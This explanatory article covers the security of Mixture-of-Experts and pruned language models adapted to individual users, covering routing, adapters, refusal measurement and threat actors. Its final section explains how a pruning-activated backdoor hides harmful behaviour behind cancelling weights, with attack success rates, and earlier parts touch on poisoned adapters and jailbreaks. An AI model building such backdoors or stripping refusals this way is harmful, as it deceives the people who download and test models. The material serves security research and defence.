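# Security of Mixture-of-Experts and pruned language models adapted to individual users

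## How expert routing, pruning and personal adaptation work

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, whose computations depend on billions of learned values called weights. Developers usually train one set of weights for all users. To make a model write like a particular person, or make it small enough to run on that person's computer, someone can modify the trained model by training a small part of it on the person's text, choosing which parts run, or deleting weights that seem unnecessary for that text.

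Changing a model's style or speed can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, because the weights that produce useful answers also produce those refusals. It can also expose one user's text to another party, or activate behaviour that a malicious supplier hid in the model before release. Much of the research on these risks concerns Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) models, which run only some of their parts on any given token.

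### Inside a Mixture-of-Experts layer

An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights on every token. In an MoE model, some layers hold many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, in which every expert ran on every input and a gate only set how their outputs were mixed. Shazeer and colleagues (2017) let a network skip the experts with low gate scores, so developers could add experts without adding much computation per token.

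A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, the vector x. A small network called the router computes a score for each expert and, in most models, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then runs the k experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its weight and adds the results together. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router computes. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write the whole layer as

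y = g · s(x) + Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(x)

where s is the shared expert, g is the strength of its contribution (zero if the model has none), fᵢ is expert i, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over the k selected experts only.

In a layer with four experts, A to D, and k = 2, the router might give the experts weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for one token, so only A and B run. Some models use the weights 0.40 and 0.30 unchanged, while others divide each by their sum, 0.70, so that they add up to one, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. If A's output at some position in the vector is 2.0 and B's is −1.0, the layer produces 0.50 without rescaling and 0.71 with it.

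Either convention works, because training adapts the rest of the network to it. The difference matters when someone lowers k in a trained model. With k = 1, only A runs, and its weight is 0.40 without rescaling and 1.00 with it. Without rescaling, then, dropping an expert also shrinks the routed experts' combined share of the output. Li's general formula always includes rescaling, but actual models vary. Of the nine that Potraghloo and colleagues examined, four rescale (including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B) and five don't (including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite).

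The design makes a model cheap to run but not small to store. Li approximates the number of weights that work on a token as

active ≈ dense + (k/N) · routed + shared

where N is the number of routed experts per layer, "routed" counts all the weights inside them, and "dense" counts everything outside the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights, of which about 3.4 billion are active per token, and its routers select 8 of 128 experts. It has no shared expert. Solving for the unknowns puts roughly 29 billion weights in the routed experts and under 2 billion everywhere else. Anybody who wants to shrink this model will look at the experts first.

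Each MoE layer has its own router. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers and selects eight experts per token in each, so every token produces a record of 384 selections and their weights. This record, called the model's routing, depends on the text, so it can become a privacy problem.

Despite their name, experts often don't specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry. During training, developers push the router to spread tokens fairly evenly, because an overloaded expert slows down processing. Li notes that an even load doesn't prove that the experts have specialized usefully. Whether a few experts account for most of a model's refusal behaviour therefore has to be measured for each model.

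### Which models use experts

Potraghloo and colleagues state that most recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have MoE layers. The models in Li's survey differ in how many experts they have and how many they select for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts per layer, selects 8 and has no shared expert. GPT-OSS-120B also has 128 but selects 4. Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts and selects 8, so it uses about 33 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token.

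Newer releases continue the pattern. Version 0.27.0 (August 2026) of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on a server, added support for Kimi K3 (which has a shared expert), MoE models in the Qwen3.5 family, and K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B. By a common naming convention, "750B-A37B" means that the model has 750 billion weights in total, of which 37 billion are active.

### Deleting weights, deleting experts, running fewer experts

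Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero to make a model smaller or faster. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes it in two steps. An algorithm first scores each weight's importance, often using a small sample of text called calibration data, and then zeroes the weights that score below a threshold. A common target is half of all weights when no retraining follows. A personalized version would use the user's own writing as the calibration data. Pruning is "unstructured" if the zeros may fall anywhere and "structured" if whole blocks are removed. Structured pruning suits the hardware better but usually reduces accuracy more or needs extensive retraining.

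The 2:4 pattern is a compromise between flexibility and speed. The algorithm must zero two of every four consecutive weights. If it chooses by size alone, 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05 becomes 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0. Some graphics processors (GPUs) can use this regularity to run faster, but the algorithm must zero two weights in a group even when all four matter.

Expert pruning permanently deletes whole experts. If pruning removes B from the four-expert layer, the same token goes to A and C, with weights rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33, so C now processes a token that the original model did not send to it. An alternative is to merge several experts into one, but Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) found in *REAP the Experts* that pruning works better on tasks that require generating text.

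Models vary widely in how many experts they can lose before their performance drops. vLLM's guide *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* reports that deleting half the experts with the method Lasby and colleagues proposed cut Qwen3-30B-A3B from 57 to 30 GiB and left its score on school mathematics problems at about 97%. The same cut reduced the smaller Moonlight-16B-A3B's score from 83% to 14%. vLLM attributes the difference to Moonlight's experts being less redundant. The test did not measure how pruning affected refusal.

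Expert reduction keeps all the experts in the model but runs fewer of them per token at serving time. In the four-expert layer, lowering k from 2 to 1 sends the token to A alone. The model takes up as much memory as before, but the GPU reads fewer expert weights at each step. This makes serving faster when a server handles only a few requests at once, because reading weights is what limits speed in that case. The operator can return to the old k at any time. Potraghloo and colleagues cite a study of twelve MoE models that recommends starting with about two thirds of the usual number of experts per token. The change takes one line of configuration in vLLM and llama.cpp, another common program for running models.

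Pruning tools have changed since some of the security research was published. In October 2025, Egashira and colleagues described weight pruning as a built-in feature of vLLM, with three algorithms available. LLM Compressor, the vLLM project's library for shrinking models, has since dropped sparse compression, including the 2:4 pattern. In *What is LLM Compressor?*, vLLM attributes this to a lack of hardware support and user interest. Expert pruning has taken its place. vLLM introduced REAP in version 0.13.0 of the library, and the current reference page, *llmcompressor.modifiers.pruning*, lists only two methods, REAP and MoNe. MoNe replaces each unwanted expert with a constant, the expert's average output on the calibration data. NVIDIA also documents an example in its Model Optimizer toolkit that prunes an MoE hybrid from 30 billion weights to 22 billion, with about 3 billion active.

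This shift affects how far the older experiments apply. Egashira and colleagues studied a pruning-activated attack, in which a model behaves normally until someone prunes it. They designed the attack for pruning that zeroes individual weights in dense models. People can still prune this way with older releases or other software, so the threat remains. But results from zeroing individual weights in a dense model are weak evidence about what happens when pruning removes whole experts from an MoE model.

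### Personalizing through the prompt or the weights

A system can store what it knows about a user in the model's weights or in the prompt, the text that goes into the model with each request. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers put in the prompt: profile fields such as age or occupation, a written description of the person, preferences inferred from past choices, and passages from stored conversations. Adding this information to the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. An operator can keep a stored profile out of all later requests by deleting it, but until then, whoever runs the model receives the personal information again with every request.

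The other place is the weights. Luo and colleagues write the user's model as

θᵤ = θ + Δθᵤ

where θ stands for the weights of the base model and Δθᵤ for a change computed from the user's information. They introduce the formula for methods that train the model, but it describes pruning just as well: there Δθᵤ is minus the old value at every deleted weight, and zero elsewhere. Prompts no longer need to carry the information. In exchange, it becomes entangled with the model, and Luo and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to isolate, control or remove.

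Storing a full set of changed weights for every user would be very expensive. A thousand personal copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 57 GiB each, would take up about 61 terabytes. Developers therefore train adapters, which are small sets of added weights for one user or group, and leave the base model unchanged. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, adds 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep one base model in memory and attach the current user's adapter.

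Even a small adapter can do harm. People can share adapters as files, and Luo and colleagues cite attacks in which someone distributes a poisoned adapter that behaves well until it receives a particular kind of input. In an MoE model, an adapter that leaves the router unchanged can still change the router's scores by altering the vector x that reaches it. In the four-expert layer, B scored 0.30 and C scored 0.20, so it would not take a large shift to swap their order.

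Pruning a model for one person is still mostly a proposal. Luo and colleagues call it underexplored and note that existing methods prune for a subject area, such as mathematics or code. They suggest using one user's data instead in future research. Experiments on subject-area or generic text can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it would cause problems with a sample as small and peculiar as one person's messages.

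### Refusal, and how researchers measure its loss

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text too. Developers add refusal afterwards, through further training. They can show the model harmful requests paired with answers that decline. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then moves the language model toward answers with a high predicted score. Where the reviewers preferred a refusal to instructions for a crime, refusals become more likely. In the form that Luo and colleagues give, training maximizes the average of

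r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the request, y is the answer, r is the predicted score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and π₀ is the same probability in a reference version of the model. The second term penalizes differences from the reference version, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

This training changes the model's own tendencies rather than adding a separate filter, so later editing can affect them. Potraghloo and colleagues collect earlier findings on how shallow the change can be. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal vectors and found that the model stops refusing when they remove it. Other groups found that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a response, so a model that starts off complying tends to continue. Many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal)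 target these first tokens, for instance by forbidding apologies or dictating the first words of the answer.

The standard measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Papers often call it the attack success rate (ASR), even when the test involves no attack. Potraghloo and colleagues computed theirs from 472 requests taken from two public collections, and used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to label each response as safe or harmful. Egashira and colleagues used 300 other requests, had GPT-4.1-mini grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or a 5 as harmful. Because the requests and grading methods differ, the two papers' rates can't be compared directly.

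Even within one experiment, the measured rate of harmful compliance depends on who labels the answers. After one change to the model Qwen1.5-MoE, the rate rose by 18.4 percentage points when Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers and by 13.6 when human annotators did. Under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE already gave harmful answers to 46.6% of the requests. Measuring an adaptation's effect therefore requires comparing the adapted model with the original on the same requests, with the same judge. A careful test also counts refusals of harmless questions, since a model that refuses everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero.

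### Who could cause harm

The possible culprits differ a good deal in what they can reach.

| Who | What they can touch | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the model or adapter | All its weights before release, nothing afterwards | Whoever downloads it, and the people they serve |
| Another user on the same server | Their own requests, and any timing or memory traces they can observe | The user whose text those traces reveal |
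| The server's operator | Weights, routing, settings and all text that passes through | Users whose text the operator misuses |
| The user | Prompts and personal training data; on their own machine, everything | People against whom the user turns the answers |
| Nobody (accident) | Ordinary tuning data, calibration data and speed settings | Users who get worse answers, and anyone whom a newly compliant model helps to harm |

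In the scenario of Egashira and colleagues, the attacker supplies the model and can alter all of it before uploading it, but doesn't know which pruning algorithm, pruning level or calibration data the downloader will choose. The downloader unintentionally triggers the hidden behaviour by pruning the model.

Another user on the same server has far less access, and the danger comes from sharing the server. Because the choice of experts depends on the text, Luo and colleagues list routing as a side channel, a trace such as timing or memory use from which an observer can infer hidden data. Some methods for speeding up a server also steer tokens toward experts that other requests in the same batch already need. Potraghloo and colleagues point out that, under those methods, what the model computes for one person depends partly on other people's requests.

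A real case can fit more than one row. In one that Potraghloo and colleagues consider, an honest operator turns on expert reduction after checking only that accuracy holds up, and a malicious user who knows nothing about the setting gets more harmful answers than before. The case combines an accidental mistake by the operator with deliberate misuse by the user.

Other accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Luo and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023) for the finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are benign. vLLM's guide warns that expert pruning may delete the experts for a topic as irrelevant if the calibration data leave out that topic. One person's messages leave out many topics, and most people's messages contain few harmful requests for a model to refuse.

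## Choosing a way to adapt the model to each user

A narrow sample of one person's messages can distort a model, and how badly depends partly on which parts of the model the sample can change. Luo and colleagues arrange the published expert-based designs by how finely they divide users. In the coarsest designs, all users share the same experts. Finer designs assign separate experts to groups of users, then to patterns of behaviour, and the finest keep changing the routing while the person uses the model. The finer designs generally need more information about the user.

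### One set of experts for everyone

Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *P-React*, built a model that takes on a personality. They used the Big Five, a scheme from psychology that scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An earlier version of the work, which Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) titled *P-Tailor*, sets out the mechanics. Each trait has a high and a low setting, which makes ten settings in all. The user selects one, and the router turns it into weights for 16 experts:

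ωᵢ = softmax(pᵢG)

Here pᵢ is a learned vector for setting i, G is the router's matrix, and softmax turns the router's scores into weights. The formula does not use the user's text, so every token gets the same mixture. The experts are LoRA adapters attached to a dense model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and all 16 run every time.

The system needs to store only each user's chosen setting, which is good for privacy. But the model is hardly personalized, because two people who both select high extraversion get the same one.

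Luo and colleagues call this design "non-specialized" and blame its weak personalization on that. The label doesn't fit. In early trials the router did tend to give different personalities similar weights, so Dan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

L = Σ |ωᵢ · ωⱼ|, summed over all pairs of different settings

Training penalizes the dot product of two settings' expert weights, which pushes the settings toward different experts. If both settings weight a pair of experts at 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.50. If one uses 0.9 and 0.1 and the other uses 0.1 and 0.9, it falls to 0.18. The published P-React keeps this penalty.

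Dan and colleagues tested P-Tailor with a personality questionnaire and had GPT-3.5 score its answers from 1 to 5. The average gap between the high and low settings was 3.72 points, compared with 3.55 without the penalty and 3.12 for GPT-4 prompted with a description of the personality. GPT-3.5 had also written the training dialogues, so its scores may share the biases of the data. The experiment measured only personality, so it doesn't show whether a model trained to be disagreeable also answers more harmful requests.

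### Experts for groups of users

Most users supply too little text for much training. *PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a layer of groups between the whole population and the individual. First, one adapter learns the task from everybody's data. Several group adapters then learn what the common adapter missed. Finally, each user gets their own adapter while the earlier ones stay fixed. The base model is again dense (Llama-2-7B), and each group adapter acts as an expert.

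Nobody assigns people to groups by hand. The group-stage router computes

ω = softmax(h), with h = softmax(xM) + softmax(uMᵤ)

where x represents the text, u is a learned vector for the user, and M and Mᵤ are learned matrices. A penalty borrowed from P-Tailor, with users in place of personality settings, pushes different users toward different experts.

An operator can't rely on this formula to isolate the groups from one another. Each of its two terms lies between 0 and 1, so no entry of h can exceed 2. Suppose there are four groups, and both a user's text and the user's vector point entirely to group A. The weight on A is then e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71, and each of the other groups still gets about 0.10. Every group's training data therefore influences every user's answers to some degree.

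In the last stage, a second router mixes in group experts based on the output of the user's own adapter. If bad data corrupt the adapter, they therefore distort both its direct contribution to the answer and the choice of group experts.

For 100 users, the personal adapters hold 552 million weights. That is 5.5 million each, or about 11 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested PROPER on LaMP, a public set of personalization tasks that includes predicting a reviewer's ratings and rewriting tweets in the author's style. The gains were uneven. PROPER tagged movies as a given user would with an accuracy of 0.75, against 0.61 for OPPU, an earlier method that trains one adapter per user without groups, and 0.59 for the best method that used only prompts. But at predicting which paper a researcher would cite, PROPER scored 0.69, while a prompt with a written profile of the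 user scored 0.76. A prompt containing one retrieved item from the user's history also beat PROPER at rewriting tweets. When writing titles for scholarly papers, the full system produced titles that had no more words in common with the real ones than those from the first-stage adapter, which all users share.

Luo and colleagues point out that adapting a model to groups of users works poorly for people near the edge of a group and doesn't account for differences within a group. For example, someone who writes formally at work and casually at home doesn't fit a group defined by either style.

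### Experts for patterns of behaviour

The lawyer's problem has a neat mathematical form. Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts*, model one person's data as a mixture of several kinds of text, in which kind m makes up a share αₘ. They prove that, for squared-error loss and under some conditions on how the kinds are represented, the best single adapter for that person is

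θ* = Σ αₘθₘ*

where θₘ* is the best adapter for kind m alone. In other words, it is an average.

Suppose 70% of a person's text is formal letters and 30% is casual messages, and the adapter is a single number for formality, ideally 1 for letters and 0 for messages. The value with the lowest average squared error is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 on the letters and 0.49 on the messages, so the error is more than five times as large on the rarer kind of writing. A router that recognized each kind and used the right value would make no error. Language models are trained with a different loss, for which Salehi and colleagues show that the result holds only approximately.

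That is the argument for choosing experts by what someone is doing instead of who they are. Luo and colleagues name two systems that work this way, both for recommendation. AW-MoE, from *Attention Weighted Mixture of Experts with Contrastive Learning for Personalized Ranking* (2023), ranks products in online shops. iLoRA, from *Customizing Language Models with Instance-wise LoRA for Sequential Recommendation* (2024), adapts a language model to predict what a user will want next from their earlier choices. In both, the experts capture different patterns of behaviour, and one person can draw on different experts at different times.

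A router that relies on a user's behaviour needs a record of it, so the operator has to keep a history of clicks or purchases, or receive one with each request. Behaviour can also be misleading, since someone who spends December buying presents for a nephew will look like a different shopper. An attacker could exploit the router's dependence on behaviour. Luo and colleagues warn of attacks in which tiny changes to the input redirect the choice of experts and produce harmful outputs.

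Evidence from recommender systems doesn't easily apply to chatbots. A recommender that picks the wrong expert suggests the wrong product, but it isn't expected to refuse dangerous questions as a chatbot is. Luo and colleagues' other examples of this design come mostly from healthcare and from predicting where people will go next.

### Routing that changes during use

In all the designs so far, the router stops learning when training ends. TAMER (2025) keeps adjusting it while the model runs, a technique called test-time adaptation. Luo and colleagues describe it as tracking the changing state of a user or patient, but they give no test results for it. Such a system has to store a constantly changing routing state in addition to the ordinary weights, and it needs a steady supply of signals from the person. It also risks becoming unstable.

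### Whether particular experts hold personal behaviour

If a user's personal behaviour were stored in a few known experts, an operator could inspect those experts, keep them separate from other users', and delete them on request. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) looked for such experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Unlike P-Tailor and PROPER, it worked with the experts that MoE models already contain.

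Adapting each model took two steps. The first was to train only the routers on examples of stated preferences and count which experts the retrained routers selected most often. The second was to train only those experts. Each example combined a question, a system message (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) and an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to suit that message. The messages described preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.

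To find what had changed, Islam and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature j has one vector for the personalized model and one for the original. The difference in their lengths, a and b, gives a score:

Δⱼ = ½ · [(a − b) / max(a, b) + 1]

A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5, and one with lengths 1.0 and 0.2 scores 0.9. Islam and colleagues counted a feature as belonging to personalization if it scored above 0.9. Only 157 of 65,536 features qualified in Qwen3, 111 of 65,536 in OLMoE and 132 of 131,072 in Mixtral.

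They then matched each feature to the experts that processed its tokens unusually often. In Qwen3, the matched experts barely overlapped from one feature to another (0.94 on a scale where 1 means no overlap), and repeating the match on different samples gave fairly consistent results (0.81). For a feature that tracked how much the audience already knew, a single expert received 52% of the tokens on which the feature was active, while the average expert processes about 6% of tokens. However, the other 48% bypassed that expert, and seven other experts also processed each token it received.

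Two interventions support a causal link. Adding the personalization features to the original model's activity brought its predictions closer to the personalized model's than adding the same number of random features did. Raising the router's scores for the matched experts in the original model also worked better than raising them for random experts. This second result doesn't show that the matched experts are necessary for personal behaviour, although Islam and colleagues say they are. Testing this would require switching them off in the personalized model and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

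The study is decent evidence that some experts handle particular kinds of stated preference, but it doesn't show that anybody could find or delete one individual's habits by looking for that person's experts. The training data are in English and describe invented preferences of types of user, and the analysis covers one layer per model. Adaptation helped most on a test with the same format as the training data. It helped less on LaMP and the related LongLaMP, where the model has to work out a person's preferences from their history. In OLMoE and Qwen3, more than 80% of the features were active mainly on the system message, where the preference is stated, and not on the answer.

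About a fifth of OLMoE's personalization features concerned harmlessness, so training meant to adjust tone can evidently also involve features related to harm. Islam and colleagues did not test refusal.

### Worse service for users with little or unusual data

Zhang and colleagues report that the most active 10% of users supply 85% of the data, so on average each of them contributes about 51 times as much as each of the other users. If the training loss adds up all examples, the other 90% of users account for only 15% of it. The router learns whatever distinctions help the heavy users, and a light user's text goes to experts that mostly learned from other people. Luo and colleagues warn that specialized experts can amplify this bias between groups.

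A group expert can help a user who has little data, but it can hurt one whose data is unusual. Somebody who has written only ten reviews may still resemble thousands of other reviewers, and a group expert can fill in what the ten reviews leave out. Somebody who mixes two languages within a sentence may have written plenty and still resemble nobody, in which case a group expert would pull the model toward people who write differently.

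PROPER's tests address only scarcity of user data. For the 100 least active users, its average error in predicting ratings was 0.303, compared with 0.327 for OPPU's ungrouped adapters. On the standard set of 100 test users, PROPER's error was 0.178. Grouping therefore reduced the error for inactive users, but most of the gap between them and the standard set remained. Scarcity didn't hurt results on every task, since scores on scholarly titles were higher for the inactive users than for the standard set.

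Luo and colleagues recommend two remedies, FFT-MoE (2025) and HFedMoE (2026). They discuss both for federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices and only the resulting changes to the model go to a central server. Some federated designs also keep the router on the device for privacy. Both methods add a term to the training objective that accounts for how much the participants' data differ, so that participants with the most data don't dominate training. Luo and colleagues write that this ensures fair personalization for people with limited or lopsided data, but they give no figures to support this strong claim. They also don't identify the models tested or mention any safety tests.

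Salehi and colleagues tested their own federated method, FedSEE, which reconstructs an expert for each kind of text from the participants' mixed contributions, then routes each input among those experts. They report that it beat the strongest competing method by 2.9 points on average and by 3.7 points for the worst-served quarter of participants. It was also the only method in the comparison that avoided negative transfer, where learning from others makes the result worse.

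FedSEE needs a small public set of labelled examples for each kind of text, and its guarantee assumes that each kind has at least one participant whose data consists almost entirely of it. A bilingual family's private way of writing is unlikely to meet either condition, so the most unusual users may still not benefit. The scores also measure task performance, not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

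Routers are usually trained to spread tokens evenly across experts, which keeps the hardware busy. Salehi and colleagues also find that this can serve an individual user poorly. For the person whose data is 70% letters and 30% messages, using two experts equally would send some letters to the expert for messages.

Operators can easily copy one part of this work by reporting results separately for the worst-served quarter of users. The average can be good even when the adaptation made the model worse for a group of people.

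### Instability when experts or routing keep changing

Zhang and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed, so a PROPER adapter slowly goes out of date as the user's preferences change. Updating the model continually avoids this, but Luo and colleagues warn that the experts may then oscillate or accumulate errors.

The formality example shows how oscillation can arise. Suppose the person writes letters from Monday to Friday and casual messages at the weekend. Every evening the system moves its formality value s toward that day's ideal t:

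s ← s + η(t − s)

With a step size η of 0.3, the value settles into a weekly swing from 0.44 on Monday morning to 0.91 on Friday evening, even though the person hasn't changed. With a step size of 0.03, it stays between 0.69 and 0.74, but after a real change of habits it would take about 23 days to move halfway to its new level. With a single adapter, reducing the swing therefore slows the response to real changes. Separate experts for letters and messages would avoid the swing, provided that the router could tell the two apart and did not itself change.

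A small change in a router's weights can cause a jump in the layer's output, because an expert is either in the top k or not. Suppose a four-expert layer with k = 2 and no rescaling has weights of 0.400 for A, 0.251 for B, 0.249 for C and 0.100 for D, and that A outputs 2.0, B −1.0 and C 1.0. The layer runs A and B and produces 0.55. If an update swaps the weights of B and C, a change of 0.002 each, the layer runs A and C and produces 1.05, nearly double the original output.

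Routing errors can also reinforce themselves. If an update sends a token to the wrong expert and the system then trains that expert on the token, the same mistake becomes more likely next time. Using the user's reaction as the training signal makes this worse, because people react to the answers they got rather than the ones they should have got.

Luo and colleagues list three remedies. They act on the structure of the model or the way it is updated, and don't just add another penalty to the loss:

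- ERMoE (2025) rewrites each expert's weights in terms of a set of basic directions and sends a token to the experts whose directions fit it best. The choice then depends on what the experts contain. ("Alignment" in descriptions of this method means geometric fit and has nothing to do with human values.)
- SR-MoE (2026) puts mathematical constraints on the router so that it assigns tokens to experts more consistently. Constraints of the spectral kind that it uses generally limit how far a small change in the input can move the output.
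- DES-MoE (2025) is meant for a model that has to learn several subject areas. It adapts the routing, keeps the training signal for one area from altering experts that serve another, and fine-tunes in stages.

Luo and colleagues give no results on language models or safety for these three either. The mechanisms could plausibly make routing steadier, but a steady router can still send harmful requests to experts that comply, so refusal would still need to be tested. Steadier routing would keep the results of such a test valid for longer. This matters when a model updates itself every evening, because by Friday it is no longer the model that was tested on Monday.

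### Pruning for one person

Pruning on one person's text would need no extra experts, but it is still mostly a proposal extrapolated from pruning for a subject area. Luo and colleagues' examples of subject-area pruning include D-Pruner, which estimates how important each weight is to specialist and general ability combined, and MixCal, which uses text from the subject area to improve a pruned model's performance in it. Extending this approach to one user is difficult because a collection of mathematics problems covers mathematics far better than a few hundred messages cover everything their author might ask.

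Pruning a model separately for each user takes a lot of storage on a shared server. Each user's list of which weights to keep takes one bit per weight, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which is roughly 80 times the size of one of PROPER's personal adapters. Pruning makes more sense on the user's own machine, which needs only one version.

### The designs compared

For an operator who cares mainly about security, a fixed model with a good prompt is the sensible default. It did as well as trained adapters on several LaMP tasks, and it leaves the weights as they were when the developer tested them. Adding personal context to the prompt can even improve safety. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation in seven sensitive areas in which it raised safety scores by 43.2%. The drawback is that every request then includes personal text. Training for each user is worth the extra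 risk only when it clearly improves results on the task, as it did for movie tags.

| Design | Stored for each user | What picks the expert | Failure it invites | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, prompt alone | Profile or history, as text | The model's original router, if it has one | Exposure of personal text with each request | Close to trained adapters on several LaMP tasks, ahead on some |
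| P-React | A personality setting | The user's chosen setting | The same model for everyone with that setting | Personality questionnaire, for the earlier P-Tailor |
| PROPER | A learned vector and an adapter of 5.5 million weights | The text, the user's vector and the personal adapter | Poor fit for people between groups | Six LaMP tasks on a dense model |
| iLoRA, AW-MoE | A history of behaviour | Patterns in that behaviour | Misleading or manipulated behaviour | Recommendation and product ranking |
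| TAMER | A changing routing state, plus continuing signals | A router that adapts during use | Oscillation and accumulating errors | No results in Luo and colleagues' survey |
| Training routers, then selected experts | Nothing in the experiment; retrained weights if done per user | The retrained router | Mistaking a group's preferences for one person's | Three MoE models, mostly with invented preferences |
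| Pruning on the user's data | A list of the weights to keep | No added router; importance scores decide what to delete | Loss of abilities that the user's text doesn't show | Subject-area data |

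## Checking a downloaded model before pruning or fine-tuning it

Every design in the table starts from a model that somebody else trained. Many people download theirs from a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an altered copy of a well-known model and call it an improvement. The copy may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd pair of words. *BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found a model on Hugging Face with what was probably a backdoor.

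Testing the model straight after the download is an obvious precaution, but it isn't enough, because a pruning-activated attack takes effect only later.

### How pruning can activate hidden behaviour

A supplier can predict fairly well which weights pruning will delete. Egashira and colleagues designed a pruning-activated attack that relies on this. The attacker trains harmful behaviour into weights that will probably survive pruning, then cancels it out by training weights that pruning will probably delete. The model behaves normally until the user prunes it, which removes the cancelling weights and leaves the harmful behaviour.

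Suppose a model answers a harmful request whenever a certain sum exceeds 1. Four weights contribute 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the model refuses. Pruning the two smaller weights raises the sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the model answers.

The common pruning algorithms give high scores to largely the same weights. Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute value, |W|. Wanda multiplies this by the size of the weight's inputs on the calibration data, which gives |W| · ‖X‖. SparseGPT's formula is more complicated, but under a simplifying approximation it reduces to the square of Wanda's score, which ranks the weights in the same order. An attacker who estimates one of these scores therefore has a fair estimate of the others.

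The estimates were accurate. In most tests, pruning deleted more than 99% of the cancelling weights. The share fell to between 92% and 94% when SparseGPT used the 2:4 pattern.

### How often the attack worked

Egashira and colleagues attacked five dense models with 7 to 9 billion weights and pruned each in seven ways. They used Wanda and SparseGPT, each at 20% sparsity, at 50% sparsity and in the 2:4 pattern, and magnitude pruning at 20%. They left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it severely degrades even a model that hasn't been attacked. It cut the original Qwen2.5-7B's average benchmark score from 71 to 25.

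The tests covered three kinds of harm. In the main results, pruned models answered up to 95.7% of harmful requests, refused up to 98.7% of harmless ones, and inserted a brand name ("McDonald's") into up to 99.5% of answers. In tests on additional models, the first two figures reached 96.3% and 99.5%.

The table gives harmful compliance rates for the jailbreak version of the attack, with the rate for the untouched original in brackets.

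| Model | Not pruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% (7.7%) | 95.7% (8.0%) | 50.7% (25.0%) | 93.0% (22.0%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.0% (7.3%) | 92.3% (9.0%) | 19.3% (18.7%) | 92.3% (16.3%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% (3.0%) | 94.3% (2.7%) | 70.7% (17.0%) | 80.7% (3.7%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% (0.0%) | 89.3% (0.0%) | 30.3% (2.3%) | 91.0% (1.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.7% (43.7%) | 93.7% (44.3%) | 55.7% (62.3%) | 91.7% (53.3%) |

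Before pruning, a tampered model can look safer than the original. The altered Mistral-7B answered 6.7% of harmful requests, while the original answered 43.7%, so anyone choosing by a safety test would pick the tampered model. Ordinary quality checks wouldn't have exposed the tampering either. On Qwen, Llama and OLMo, average benchmark scores fell by at most 2.9 points, and the jailbreak versions refused less than 4% of harmless questions.

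Whether a test reveals tampering can depend on the pruning method. After SparseGPT pruned it to the 2:4 pattern, the tampered Llama answered 19.3% of harmful requests, almost the same as an honest Llama pruned the same way. After Wanda pruned it to 50% sparsity, it answered 92.3%. A user who tested only the SparseGPT version would have no reason to suspect the model.

Larger models were also vulnerable. A tampered Qwen2.5-32B answered 90.7% of harmful requests after pruning with Wanda at 50% sparsity, but 41.0% after pruning with SparseGPT at the same sparsity. Nobody used an individual's data to prune any of the models.

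### Defences against the pruning attack

Egashira and colleagues tried several defences against the jailbreak version and found none that worked reliably.

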